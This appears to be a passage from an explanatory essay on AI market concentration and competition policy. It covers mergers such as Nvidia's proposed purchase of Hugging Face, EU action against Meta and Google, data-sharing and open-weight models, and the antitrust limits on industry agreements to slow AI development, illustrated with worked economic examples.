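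Blocking a merger can't make both firms profitable. In the earlier entry example, training costs 4 and four firms just break even. If a merger left three, buyers would lose 3.9 through higher prices, while the firms would gain 6.8, mostly because they would pay for one fewer training run. An authority that protects buyers would block the merger, but if training then became any more expensive, one of the four firms would have to leave anyway.

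Korinek and Vipra think this kind of pressure contributed to the takeovers of three smaller developers, Inflection AI, Adept and Character.ai. They want authorities to have more power to block such deals in advance, because business secrets may change hands before a court can undo a merger. They also want oversight of investments and exclusive contracts, which can tie firms together without a formal purchase. *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) reports that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six large technology firms.

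The largest current case involves two companies at different layers of the AI supply chain. In September 2026, the chip designer Nvidia confirmed that it would buy Hugging Face, where developers share models and data, for $12.93 billion. The companies sell different things, so the deal hardly changes the HHI in either market. US officials are instead worried about distribution. *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters story published by NDTV and based on two unnamed sources, reports that the Department of Justice has asked whether Nvidia would capture "a fundamental distribution point for AI".

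If its deal for Hugging Face closes, Nvidia could, for example, make models that run best on its own chips easier to find. Under the proposal, Hugging Face would remain independent and would not favour Nvidia's hardware, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). On 4 December the deal still needed regulatory clearance, and the companies hoped to complete it in the first half of 2027. The authorities could make the promise of equal treatment a binding condition, but someone would have to monitor compliance for years.

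The questions about Hugging Face add to a longer investigation of Nvidia. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* reports that officials have also examined a 2025 deal in which Nvidia licensed technology from the chip start-up Groq and hired its engineers. They have explored whether Nvidia unfairly offered more AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. The department may not sue. Authorities in the US, UK, EU, France, South Korea and China have looked into Nvidia, but by December 2025 Kirkwood considered these efforts largely stalled.

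Stopping a merger between a supplier and its customer can also keep prices high. Suppose demand for a product is 10 minus its price, and production costs nothing. If one firm makes the product and another resells it, the maker charges 5 and the reseller charges 7.5, because each adds its own markup. A merged firm would charge 5. This is a weak reason to allow Nvidia's deal, since much of what Hugging Face offers is already free.

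### Rules against self-preferencing

A firm with a powerful platform can favour its own assistant on it or shut out competing ones. Rules against this self-preferencing let a new provider reach customers who already use the platform, although they don't make models cheaper to build.

The European Union has moved fastest, in a case about WhatsApp. In October 2025, WhatsApp's owner, Meta, banned rival general-purpose assistants from the interface that connects businesses to the service, leaving Meta AI as the only one. Meta readmitted them in March 2026 for a fee. The European Commission concluded that this fee was, at first sight, equivalent to a ban (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). On 9 June it gave Meta five working days to restore free access.

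The European Commission's interim order against Meta was only the second such order under a 2003 regulation. Meta announced that it would appeal, according to Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform*. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the full decision rejects Meta's claims that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified keeping them out. The order lasts for up to three years while the investigation continues.

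Even this unusually quick action came almost eight months after the ban, in a market where the best model typically keeps its lead for about seven weeks. An interim order also risks error, because the authority acts before deciding whether the firm broke the law. If Meta eventually wins, it will have carried its rivals' messages free for no good legal reason, and other platforms may hesitate to open such interfaces.

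The UK has so far been more cautious about assistants. In October 2025, the CMA gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the CMA write rules for the company. It left the Gemini assistant out of scope but said it would keep this under review. In June 2026, the CMA used its new powers to let publishers keep their content out of the AI features in Google's search engine. *AI and consumer markets*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that the UK's general ban on abuse of dominance could also apply to a model provider that favours its own services or restricts rival agents. A complainant would first have to show that the provider was dominant, which would be hard while customers can choose among several good models.

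### Interoperability and portability for agents

An agent needs access to a phone's functions as well as to customers. To book a taxi, for example, it has to read the screen and operate another company's app. On Android phones, which 60 per cent of users in the EU have, Google's assistant can do things that its rivals cannot.

In July 2026, the European Commission announced binding measures for Google under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law for large platforms (*Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). Android users will be able to call up a rival to Google's assistant by voice and have it act in other apps. The changes should begin to reach them in July 2027.

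The final measures still leave Google considerable control. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) explains that rivals must get a certificate before they can use five of the features, including those for operating other apps and reading the data stored in them. Google's parent company, Alphabet, or a body it approves will issue the certificates. Alphabet can also suspend an assistant that it believes is causing serious harm.

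Certification is therefore a new fixed cost for Google's competitors, and Google helps set it. The post also criticises conditions that are hard to test, such as a requirement that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission refused to let Apple choose who could benefit. According to Wolters Kluwer, the most likely reason for the change in approach is that the Commission considers agents riskier than the connected devices in Apple's case. This concern is reasonable after the agent incidents of 2026, but an independent certifier could address it without giving Google power over its rivals.

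None of this lets users take an agent's memory with them. Portable memory would sharply limit what an agent's maker can charge, as in the earlier internet example, so a duty to provide it could help new firms a great deal. According to Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026), the CMA says agents should support interoperability and data mobility to avoid locking consumers in. This is advice on good design, not a general duty to export a user's history in a form a rival can use. Such a duty would need care, since an agent's memory may also contain passwords and other people's private messages.

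Korinek and Vipra suggest further ways to make switching easier. Common standards for APIs would help businesses change models. Aggregators could offer several providers' models for one flat fee, so that customers could try a rival without buying a second subscription.

### Making leaders share data and research

If a leader's advantage comes from data, a government can order the leader to share that data. Under the second part of the July decisions, Google must begin supplying anonymised search data to other search engines in January 2027. AI chatbots that offer search are eligible for the data, and a formula will set the price.

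In the earlier data example, the owner of the only good training data had no reason to sell it to a newcomer. If a regulator made the owner sell at a price of 2, the newcomer would enter and make a profit of 5.1. Buyers would gain 9.7 from the new competition, while the owner's profit would fall from 21 to 9.1. A firm that expects to be forced to sell has less reason to collect valuable data.

Data sharing can also conflict with privacy law. Korinek and Vipra note that limits on sharing data between firms may protect users but also strengthen the firms that already have the most data. One answer is to require a large company to keep some data in silos, so that its own AI division cannot use it either.

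Another proposal would require developers to share their research results and the leaders to give outsiders quick access to their most capable tools. This would help rivals keep up with a leader whose models speed up its own research. But it would also spread dangerous methods, and it might force a developer to share hacking abilities it had withheld for safety.

### Public computing and open weights

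Public computing is one of the few measures that directly reduce the cost of training. Korinek and Vipra mention the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which supports university researchers. Few new experts now stay at universities, as the share of new AI doctorate holders who went into industry rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to 73 per cent in 2022. Such a programme can increase the supply of skilled staff, but funding a whole new provider would cost far more. Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in half a year.

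In the entry example, a fifth firm can break even only if the government pays 1.2 of each firm's training cost of 4. The subsidy totals 6.1 for all five firms, while buyers gain only 2.7 from lower prices. Subsidizing only the newcomer would be cheaper, but the other four would then lose money and one might leave. A government could still want a fifth provider for reasons the example leaves out, such as having an alternative if another provider refuses to sell to it.

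A government can reach many more firms with open-weight models, because it needs to pay for only one training run. Korinek and Vipra regard free distribution of a trained model as economically ideal, since any number of people can use it at once. In July 2026, 25 companies, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM, signed a letter urging the US government not to place undue limits on open-weight models. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reports that the letter presented such models as a way to increase competition and give businesses more control. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted the letter. Nvidia gains when models are cheap, because customers need chips to run them. Open weights can therefore reduce concentration among model developers without reducing it among chip makers.

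The main objection to open-weight models is that their developers can't withdraw them or monitor their use, even if they turn out to help people break into computers. Korinek and Vipra support open development but warn that it would no longer be feasible for models that pose severe risks. Open models would then compete in ordinary work, while a few closed providers would sell the most dangerous capabilities.

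### Regulating a natural monopoly

A government could also accept a single provider and control its prices. In the entry example, a regulator could let a single firm charge just enough to cover its costs.

| Policy in the entry example | Firms | Price above marginal cost | Buyers' gain | Cost to taxpayers | Gain to everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2.0 | 32.0 | 0 | 32.0 |
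| Allow a merger | 3 | 2.5 | 28.1 | 0 | 34.9 |
| Subsidise training to add a firm | 5 | 1.7 | 34.7 | 6.1 | 28.6 |
| Regulate a single firm's price | 1 | 0.4 | 45.9 | 0 | 45.9 |

The regulated monopoly does best by a wide margin, because the economy pays for training only once and the price stays low. This is the traditional case for regulating electricity networks, but it is much weaker for AI because developers choose how much to spend on training. A monopoly allowed to recover everything it spends has little reason to economise, while a tight limit on what it can recover leaves it little reason to build a better model.

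Korinek and Vipra borrow a more limited idea from utility law, that similar customers should get similar service at the same price. This rule would have affected the launch of GPT-4, when OpenAI gave early access to companies such as Duolingo and Morgan Stanley but not to their competitors. It could also prevent a developer from testing a risky model with a few trusted partners, unless it included an exception for safety.

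European authorities already regulate some prices related to AI. The Meta order fixes the price of access to WhatsApp at zero, and the Google decision sets a formula for the price of search data. Both concern older products that already dominate their markets. Korinek and Vipra doubt that the Digital Markets Act can reach AI providers themselves in time, because a company must normally meet the Act's criteria for three years before the strictest duties apply.

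### Safety duties as a fixed cost

Suppose a safety law requires every developer to spend $20 million a year on testing, security and audits. That is 20 per cent of revenue for a firm with annual revenue of $100 million, and 0.2 per cent for one with $10 billion. If both had an operating margin of 15 per cent before the law, the smaller firm's margin would fall to minus 5 per cent and the larger firm's to 14.8 per cent.

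Legislators often deal with this by exempting smaller firms. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier model developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Illinois' SB 315 also has a revenue threshold. At $500 million, the hypothetical $20 million compliance cost is 4 per cent of revenue, which a growing firm can more easily bear. But a firm that grew from $490 million to $510 million would take on the full cost at once and spend all its extra revenue on compliance, so it might delay a product or sell itself to a larger company. Duties that increased gradually with revenue would avoid this.

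Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. A new laboratory with billions from investors and no customers could train a highly capable model and still fall below the revenue threshold. Complying would be a small burden for such a firm, since $20 million adds only 2 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion training run. Compliance costs are a greater threat to small companies that build agents on other people's models. The law could protect those companies by placing most duties on whoever trains the model.

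Rules can also help newcomers. The EU's AI Act requires providers to disclose more about what their models can and cannot do, which may help smaller firms compete. Korinek and Vipra weigh this against the cost of the Act's documentation and risk management requirements. They cite Google's and Anthropic's delayed launches in Europe as a sign that strict rules may leave customers there with fewer models.

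### Agreements to slow down

Some safety proposals would have the leading laboratories act together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for industry coordination on the pace of progress, outside evaluators in the laboratories, and cooperation between countries.

AI developers might want an agreement not to rush because it could earn them more. Suppose two developers would each earn $10 billion if both spent six more months on testing. If both rushed, they would lose customers because of accidents, and each would earn $7 billion. If only one rushed, it would earn $12 billion and the other $3 billion. Each would earn more by rushing, whatever the other did, so both would rush and earn $7 billion. A binding agreement to wait would give each of them $3 billion more.

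The same numbers could apply to two firms deciding whether to keep their prices high, which is why competition authorities are suspicious of such agreements. Good intentions may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the US Supreme Court rejected the argument that a ban on competitive bidding was lawful because cheap engineering could endanger the public. EU law is more flexible and can permit an agreement that promotes technical progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are necessary and enough competition remains. Laboratories might still want explicit legal protection before agreeing to anything.

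Whether an agreement to limit AI development would protect incumbents depends on its terms. Suppose the leader is four months ahead of a rival. If both stop all development for six months, the rival is still four months behind when they resume, and the leader has kept selling the better model. If the agreement only stops work on models more capable than the leader's current one, the rival can catch up during the pause, and the market becomes more competitive. A permanent limit on the size of training runs could also help followers catch up, while a licensing system controlled by existing laboratories could keep newcomers out.

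An exemption would carry less danger of a cartel if it expired after a set time, forbade any discussion of prices or customers, and let independent evaluators decide when to end the pause. A government could also set the limits itself so that the laboratories would not need to agree with one another, though they could still lobby for limits that suited them.

### More providers and earlier releases

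Having more providers may make it harder for each of them to delay a release for more testing. Suppose an extra month of testing would save a developer an expected $100 million in losses from accidents. Each rival has a 10 per cent chance of releasing an equally good model that month, and coming second would cost the developer $200 million. With three rivals, the chance that at least one releases first is 27 per cent, so waiting costs an expected $54 million and is worthwhile. With nine rivals, the chance is 61 per cent and the expected cost is $123 million, so the developer skips the extra testing.

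This result assumes that being first is worth $200 million. If nine rivals already share the market, it may be worth much less, because another firm will soon take the lead anyway. At $100 million, waiting would cost only $61 million, and the developer would test for the extra month. The pressure to skip the extra testing may therefore be strongest when a few firms compete for a very large prize, such as a lasting lead in AI research. Adding one more rival could then be dangerous, though adding many could help.

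Korinek and Vipra conclude that if AI becomes dangerous enough, governments may have to sacrifice some competition for safety. But some safety laws may not require this trade-off. If a law required every developer to test its models for a month before release, none would fall behind the others by complying, however many developers there were. The law would work less well if some developers were abroad, because they could release their models while the others were still testing.
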